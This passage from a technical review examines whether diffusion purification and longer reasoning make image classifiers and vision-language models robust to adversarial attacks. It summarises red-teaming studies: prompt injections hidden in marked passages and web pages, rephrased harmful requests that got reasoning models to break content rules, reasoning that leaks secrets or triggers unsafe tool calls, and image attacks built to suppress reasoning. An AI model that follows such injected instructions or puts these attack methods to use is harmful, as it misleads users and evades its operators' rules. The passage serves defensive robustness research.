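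Purification also did not combine well with adversarial training. One network scored 69.0% alone, 58.2% with moderate purification and 53.0% with more noise. A less robust network scored 55.3%, 54.0% and 51.5% under the same conditions. Nie and colleagues had reported that the combination helped, but they had used the less reliable gradients. As with the nine earlier defences, purification greatly helps an undefended network but can weaken one that is already robust.

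Lee and Kim designed a purifier that starts with light noise and increases it over eight rounds. On CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-28-10, it reached 55.8% robust accuracy, nine points above DiffPure, but an adversarially trained network of the same architecture scored 63.4% under AutoAttack. On ImageNet, their purifier beat an adversarially trained ResNet-50, with 42.2% robust accuracy against 39.1%, and its clean accuracy was seven points higher. The ImageNet attack used only 20 steps, compared with 200 on CIFAR-10, so the three-point lead might not hold under a longer attack.

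Purification also did well against ℓ2 attacks on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.5. When each defence is scored under whichever of two attacks was stronger against it, Lee and Kim's purifier kept 83.6% accuracy and the best adversarially trained WideResNet-28-10 in their comparison kept 78.8%. Lee and Kim rank purification lower because they compare results under PGD, which was the weaker attack on the adversarially trained networks. The adversarially trained vision transformer described earlier has since reached 85.9%. But purification had not been trained for either norm, and that flexibility is its clearest advantage over a network trained for one kind of attack.

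Diffusion-based purification takes a great deal of inference compute. DiffPure's settings imply about 100 runs of the diffusion model for each CIFAR-10 prediction, plus one of the classifier. Lee and Kim's purifier takes 470 denoising steps and averages over ten runs, for a total of 4,700 diffusion model runs per prediction, or 6,200 on ImageNet. Nie and colleagues considered even DiffPure too slow for real-time use.

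Evaluating these defences also takes a lot of compute. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested a weakened purifier with only nine diffusion steps so that gradients through the whole defence would fit in memory. A successful attack still took two days on two A100 GPUs, and worst-case accuracy was 14.1% on only 64 images that the defence had at first classified correctly. *Keep It Real* warns that the purifier's random output can also cause mistakes on images the defence usually gets right. If each pass has a 2% chance of an accidental error and an evaluator counts an image as broken after any error in 100 passes, the image will count as broken 87% of the time, even if the attack did nothing. Averaging over passes avoids this but can hide an attack that succeeds fairly often. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that researchers still disagree about how to treat randomness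 in these tests.

Newer purifiers are becoming easier to test. *NADD* (2026) uses diffusion models with 38 steps, few enough to compute full gradients during testing, and averages 20 random draws per attack step. It uses the shortened process only where it can't compute full gradients.

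## Reasoning longer before classifying

A reasoning model uses its extra compute after it receives the image, to generate text about the image before choosing a label, whereas purification happens before the classifier receives the image.

### From image to written label

A vision-language model combines an image encoder with a language model. The encoder turns the image into a list of vectors, and the language model processes these with a written prompt, such as a question and a numbered list of labels, then generates text one token at a time. When prompted for only a number, the model gives its label in the first token or two. If it is prompted to describe the image first, which is called chain-of-thought prompting, it might write that a dark bird with a white bill is swimming on a lake. The label then depends on that description as well as on the image.

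Each token takes a pass through the language model, so 500 tokens of reasoning take about a hundred times as many passes as a five-token answer. The encoder normally runs only once, so if an attack corrupts its output, the model reasons from corrupted information however long it continues.

In their 2025 study of inference compute, Wu and colleagues describe budget forcing, which sets the length of a model's reasoning. When the model reaches its token budget, the program inserts a marker that ends the reasoning, followed by "Final Answer:". If the model starts to end its reasoning early, the program inserts "Wait," and the model continues. The method doesn't ensure that the extra text is useful.

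### Attacks written in text

The strongest evidence that longer reasoning improves robustness comes from attacks on text. In January 2025, Zaremba and colleagues tested OpenAI's early reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini at several levels of reasoning effort. In some tasks, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage that the attacker controlled. The attacker could fill the passage with dozens of solved problems whose answer was always 42, or use another language model to try up to 25 different messages. At a fixed level of attacker effort, the attacker's success rate fell toward zero as the model reasoned longer. It also reached zero in most tests where the attacker hid instructions in a web page.

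Attack success didn't always fall steadily. When the attacker wanted the model to output the correct answer multiplied by seven, success at first rose with more reasoning, probably because the model needed some computation to follow the attacker's instruction. Requests for harmful information were a more important exception. Attackers could often rephrase a request so that answering it no longer clearly broke the rules, and more reasoning did little to prevent this. Zaremba and colleagues attribute the difference to ambiguity, since reasoning can help a model apply a clear rule but can't settle what an unclear rule forbids.

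Long reasoning also did not guarantee robustness in individual cases. At most effort levels, attacks succeeded more often on the 5% of answers with the longest reasoning than on those with reasoning of typical length. Some of these models seemed to get stuck in unproductive loops, although difficult inputs might also cause both long reasoning and mistakes. One prompt caused o1-mini to reason less, which made it easier to attack.

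The gains were smaller when people wrote the attacks. Forty testers still got o1-preview to break its content rules at the highest level of reasoning effort, though they needed an average of 22.6 attempts, compared with 11.0 at the lowest.

Wu and colleagues found similar gains in open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. QwQ-32B ignored about 35% of injected instructions with a reasoning budget of 100 tokens and about 75% with 16,000. Their prompts told the model not to follow such instructions. Refusals of harmful requests hardly changed with the budget, as in the earlier study.

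Longer reasoning had a disadvantage when the attacker could read it. Suppose each token has a small, independent probability p of revealing something harmful. The chance that this happens at least once in L tokens is

$$1-(1-p)^L.$$

If each reasoning token independently has a one in 10,000 chance of a lapse, the chance of at least one lapse is about 1% over 100 tokens and 80% over 16,000. When Wu and colleagues scored the reasoning instead of the final answer, one model's resistance to injected instructions fell from about 90% to below 20% over this range. They caution that a lapse in the reasoning may not matter if the final answer is still correct. It matters more if the reasoning contains a password. For a classifier that returns only a label, the main danger is that the reasoning might trigger an action. In a test with simulated tools, longer reasoning led to more unsafe tool calls.

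### The first test on attacked images

Zaremba and colleagues also tested o1-v, a version of o1 that accepts images, on Attack-Bard, a set of 200 images with perturbations of up to 16/255 built to fool Google's Bard chatbot. According to McDonald and colleagues, the attack success rate fell from 46% at the lowest amount of reasoning to 39% at the highest, where it levelled off.

The success rate here includes every wrong label, even those o1-v would have given without an attack. Accuracy on the attacked images is the remainder, which rose from 54% to 61%, a gain of about 14 images. Accuracy on the unaltered images also rose, so at least some of the gain may come from better classification in general.

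The images were a weak test of o1-v because they were optimised against other models and only transferred to it. They also transferred to GPT-4V, with a success rate of 45%. Yet o1-v still misclassified more than a third of them with the most reasoning tested.

### Reasoning needs a usable image

McDonald and colleagues (ICLR 2026) propose an explanation for the difference between text and images. Their "Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis" predicts that extra inference compute helps more when the parts of an attacked input resemble the model's training data. Adversarial training should therefore make later reasoning more useful, because it teaches the model to interpret attacked images. The model can then combine this skill with its ability to follow instructions, even if it has never seen a defensive instruction together with an attacked image.

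In a small experiment, McDonald and colleagues asked several vision-language models to describe attacked images, then gave only the descriptions to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, to classify. An ordinary model described an attacked picture of an American coot, a water bird, as a person swimming, and Claude chose "seashore" with either little or extensive reasoning. The most robust model described a black bird, possibly a duck. From that description, Claude chose the wrong bird with little reasoning and the coot with more. Across the image set, extra reasoning did not help when Claude relied on the ordinary model's descriptions.

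For their main tests, McDonald and colleagues compared three versions of LLaVA, an open vision-language model:

- LLaVA-v1.5 had no adversarial training.
- FARE-LLaVA-v1.5 had an image encoder fine-tuned against attacks of up to 2/255.
- Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5 had adversarial training at 8/255 both when its encoder was first trained and when the full model learned to follow instructions.

Their average scores under attack on four captioning and question-answering benchmarks were 1.0, 20.1 and 61.5.

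### More attack steps before failure

These models do not reason at length by default, so McDonald and colleagues first added compute by lengthening the prompt. They asked for the shape, colour or texture of an object in each of four images. As a defence, they instructed the model to trust the text in the prompt if it conflicted with the image. The text gave the correct answer, for example "A round soccer ball sits in the grass", and they repeated this sentence up to five times. They used a white-box PGD attack to try to force a particular wrong answer, such as "Cube", within 100 steps. The table gives the average number of steps to success at a perturbation budget of 64/255.

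| Model | No instruction | Correct text once | Correct text five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | 6.2 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| FARE-LLaVA-v1.5 | 6.7 | 8.0 | 9.2 |
| Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5 | 25.4 | 50.8 | 63.2 |

The most robust model gained the most, as the hypothesis predicts. At a smaller budget of 16/255, FARE-LLaVA also improved from 18.8 steps to 27.2, while the ordinary model improved only from 5.7 to 7.0. Delta2-LLaVA withstood all 100 steps at that budget even without the instruction.

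For Delta2-LLaVA, two thirds of the gain at 64/255 came from adding the instruction and the correct text once. The further rise from 50.8 to 63.2 steps is uncertain because each average has a standard error of eight to ten steps. A second run with slightly different wording showed a clearer effect of repetition, with 39.7 steps after one copy and 61.1 after five. Random words in place of the correct sentence helped less consistently. On one image, Delta2-LLaVA went from 15.5 steps with no added text to 37.5 with two sets of random words, then down to 18.0 with three.

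The number of steps to success measures how quickly an attack works, not robust accuracy. McDonald and colleagues' averages imply that they counted each failed attack as 100 steps. An average of 63 could mean that every attack succeeded after about 63 steps, leaving no correct answers. It could also mean that about half succeeded after 25 steps and the rest failed, leaving about half the answers correct.

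The task also differed from ordinary classification because the prompt contained the right answer, so a model could succeed by copying the text without recognising the object. The budget of 64/255 allows changes of up to a quarter of the full colour range, and successful attacks on Delta2-LLaVA made the ball look more like a cube. Some "wrong" answers may therefore have described the altered image fairly well.

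In a related test, McDonald and colleagues gave the model another artificial advantage by writing a correct description of the image as the start of its answer. The image contained printed text meant to take over the answer, and an attack at 16/255 tried to make the model repeat that text. Telling Delta2-LLaVA to ignore text in the image raised the attacker's loss after 300 steps from 12.4 to 21.1, so the attacker was further from succeeding. Without the description, the instruction had little effect on any of the three models. With random words in its place, the instruction raised the loss only from 11.3 to 12.3.

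### Two hundred images with and without reasoning

McDonald and colleagues' chain-of-thought experiment is closer to ordinary classification. They tested models on the Attack-Bard images and their unaltered versions, limiting responses to either five or 500 tokens. The three LLaVA models chose from 30 labels, while two much larger models, Llama-3.2-Vision (90 billion parameters) and Qwen-2.5-VL (72 billion), chose from 1,000. In the table, each arrow shows the change from a direct answer to one with reasoning, and the gap is clean accuracy minus attacked accuracy.

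| Model | Labels offered | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | 30 | 69.5% → 82.0% | 38.0% → 44.5% | 31.5 → 37.5 |
| FARE-LLaVA-v1.5 | 30 | 61.5% → 71.0% | 56.0% → 65.5% | 5.5 → 5.5 |
| Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5 | 30 | 62.0% → 72.5% | 62.0% → 73.0% | 0 → −0.5 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 1,000 | 63.5% → 68.5% | 27.0% → 27.5% | 36.5 → 41.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-72B | 1,000 | 57.0% → 67.5% | 13.0% → 18.0% | 44.0 → 49.5 |

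Reasoning raised accuracy on both clean and attacked images, but did not materially close the gap between the two for any model. For LLaVA-v1.5 the gap widened by six points. Proportionally, however, clean accuracy rose by 18% and attacked accuracy by 17%, so attacked accuracy stayed at about 54% or 55% of clean accuracy. The wider gap therefore doesn't mean that reasoning made the model easier to fool. The simplest explanation is that reasoning made the model better at recognising images in general.

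Because Delta2-LLaVA was adversarially trained, the transferred attack had no measurable effect on its accuracy even before reasoning. Reasoning then raised accuracy by 11 points on attacked images and by almost exactly as much on clean ones, so the gain isn't evidence that reasoning helped the model resist the attack.

McDonald and colleagues emphasise that the gains on attacked images were statistically significant (p < 0.01) for the two robust models, FARE-LLaVA (p = 0.0046) and Delta2-LLaVA (p = 0.0045), but not for the ordinary LLaVA-v1.5 (p = 0.042). This does not by itself show that the models differ. Delta2-LLaVA gained 4.5 points more than LLaVA-v1.5, or nine images out of 200. If the two gains vary independently, the p-values imply a standard error of roughly five points for that difference, so chance could easily account for it.

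These results better fit a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which reasoning helps with images that the model can still partly recognise, and a robust encoder seems to keep more attacked images partly recognisable. The ordinary LLaVA model gained 12.5 points on clean images but only 6.5 on attacked ones, while the robust models gained about equally on both.

The results for the two large models can't be compared directly with the others because choosing from 1,000 labels is much harder than choosing from 30, but their own changes are still informative. Neither gain on attacked images met the 0.01 threshold, and both gaps widened. These models still misclassified most of the attacked images, even with tens of billions of parameters and 500 tokens of reasoning.

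### Reasoning with a more robust encoder

McDonald and colleagues tested the hypothesis on InternVL 3.5 gpt-oss 20B, a model trained for long reasoning, before and after fine-tuning its image encoder to resist attacks. They used budget forcing to extend its reasoning to thousands of tokens. Longer reasoning significantly raised accuracy on the Attack-Bard images with the fine-tuned encoder but added little with the original one. On an image of a weevil, a beetle with a long snout, the fine-tuned model's reasoning mentioned the snout 28 times. The original model's reasoning mentioned it four times and concluded that it was absent, and the model gave the wrong label.

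This comparison is better evidence than the LLaVA one for combining adversarial training with reasoning, because the two versions use the same language model. But the plots show accuracy at different reasoning lengths only for attacked images. They show clean accuracy only for a single reasoning token, so readers can't check whether longer reasoning narrowed the gap between clean and attacked accuracy. McDonald and colleagues averaged 30 runs to reduce the effect of randomness in the generated text, but every run used the same 200 images.

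McDonald and colleagues' tests of different training settings also complicate the prediction that robust models gain most. With one reasoning token, encoders trained at a budget of 4/255 had higher accuracy under attack than encoders trained at larger budgets, but they gained less from further reasoning. They also had lower clean accuracy. McDonald and colleagues suggest that training had already achieved most of the available improvement, which would leave less for reasoning to add.

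Other work also suggests that robustness comes mainly from training. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) found that large-scale adversarial pretraining on images and text mattered more than the scale of the image model alone. Training the whole system around a robust encoder improved visual question answering under strong attacks by 11.7% over more limited methods that insert the encoder into an existing system.

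The encoder may not fully determine whether an attack succeeds, however. *Corrupted but Correct* (2026) traced the effects of attacks through each layer of a vision-language model on 200 images. The language model amplified the corrupted signal when an attack succeeded and suppressed it when the attack failed. This suggests that the language model can sometimes recover from damage to the visual features, but doesn't show that writing more text makes recovery more likely.

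### White-box attacks on the image

An attacker who knows the model can target the reasoning itself. *Stop Reasoning! When Multimodal LLM with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Meets Adversarial Image* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024) compared three white-box attacks at a budget of 16/255. The first targeted only the final answer, the second also targeted the reasoning, and the third was designed to make the model answer without reasoning first.

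On a set of science questions, reasoning before answering made a version of LLaVA more accurate under attack, but it helped much less when the attacker tried to stop the reasoning. Accuracy under attack was 1.1% when the model answered directly. With reasoning, it was 57.0% when the attacker targeted only the answer, 49.3% when the attacker also tried to change the reasoning, and 22.4% when the attacker tried to stop the reasoning.

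Part of the initial benefit probably came from inaccuracies in the attacker's gradients. To save time, Wang and colleagues computed gradients for a fixed piece of generated text, which they updated only every ten steps. As the image changed between updates, the model's reasoning could diverge from that text. Making the model answer immediately mostly avoids this problem. The comparison also favoured reasoning because it included only questions that the model had answered correctly with reasoning before the attack.

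For image classification, the benefit almost disappeared. Wang and colleagues had a model classify ImageNet pictures with 4, 8 or 16 possible labels. Under attack, its accuracy was 0% without reasoning and at most 4.7% with it, falling to at most 0.5% when the attacker tried to stop the reasoning. They suggest that written reasoning adds little to simple recognition tasks, so an attacker has less to overcome.

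In a more recent white-box test, *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) also found large losses when they attacked Qwen2.5-VL-7B at only 4/255 while it wrote out its reasoning. Accuracy on three sets of visual questions fell from 42.0% to 8.7%, from 72.7% to 10.9%, and from 56.0% to 18.3%.

Chen and colleagues also tested three models built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B that reason in a few internal vectors instead of words. These latent-reasoning models scored between 0.3% and 11.3% under attack, lower than the original model on every set. But replacing the vectors with zeros usually changed accuracy by only a few points, so the reasoning seemed to have little effect on the answers. These models therefore offer little evidence about whether reasoning that does affect the answer improves robustness.

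The model's written reasoning did affect its answers. On the third set of questions, when Chen and colleagues gave the model attacked images along with the reasoning it had written for the clean versions, accuracy rose from 18% to 52%. When they paired clean images with reasoning from attacked ones, accuracy fell from 56% to 24%. Good reasoning could largely overcome the attack, but the model rarely produced it from attacked images.

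The attack targeted the answer the model favoured just before it began to reason. An attack on the written reasoning might reduce accuracy further. Chen and colleagues showed that a reasoning model can be fragile, but they didn't vary the length of the reasoning, so their experiment doesn't show whether longer reasoning would help.

Recent commercial models remain vulnerable even when the attacker has no access to them. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) used transferred perturbations of up to 16/255 to make models describe a different picture chosen by the attacker. The attacks succeeded 98% of the time against OpenAI's reasoning model o3 and 60% against the newer GPT-6 Astra, as scored by another language model. The two models differ in too many ways to attribute the lower rate to more reasoning. In some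 cases o3 detected suspicious marks in the image, but its final answer still described the attacker's picture.
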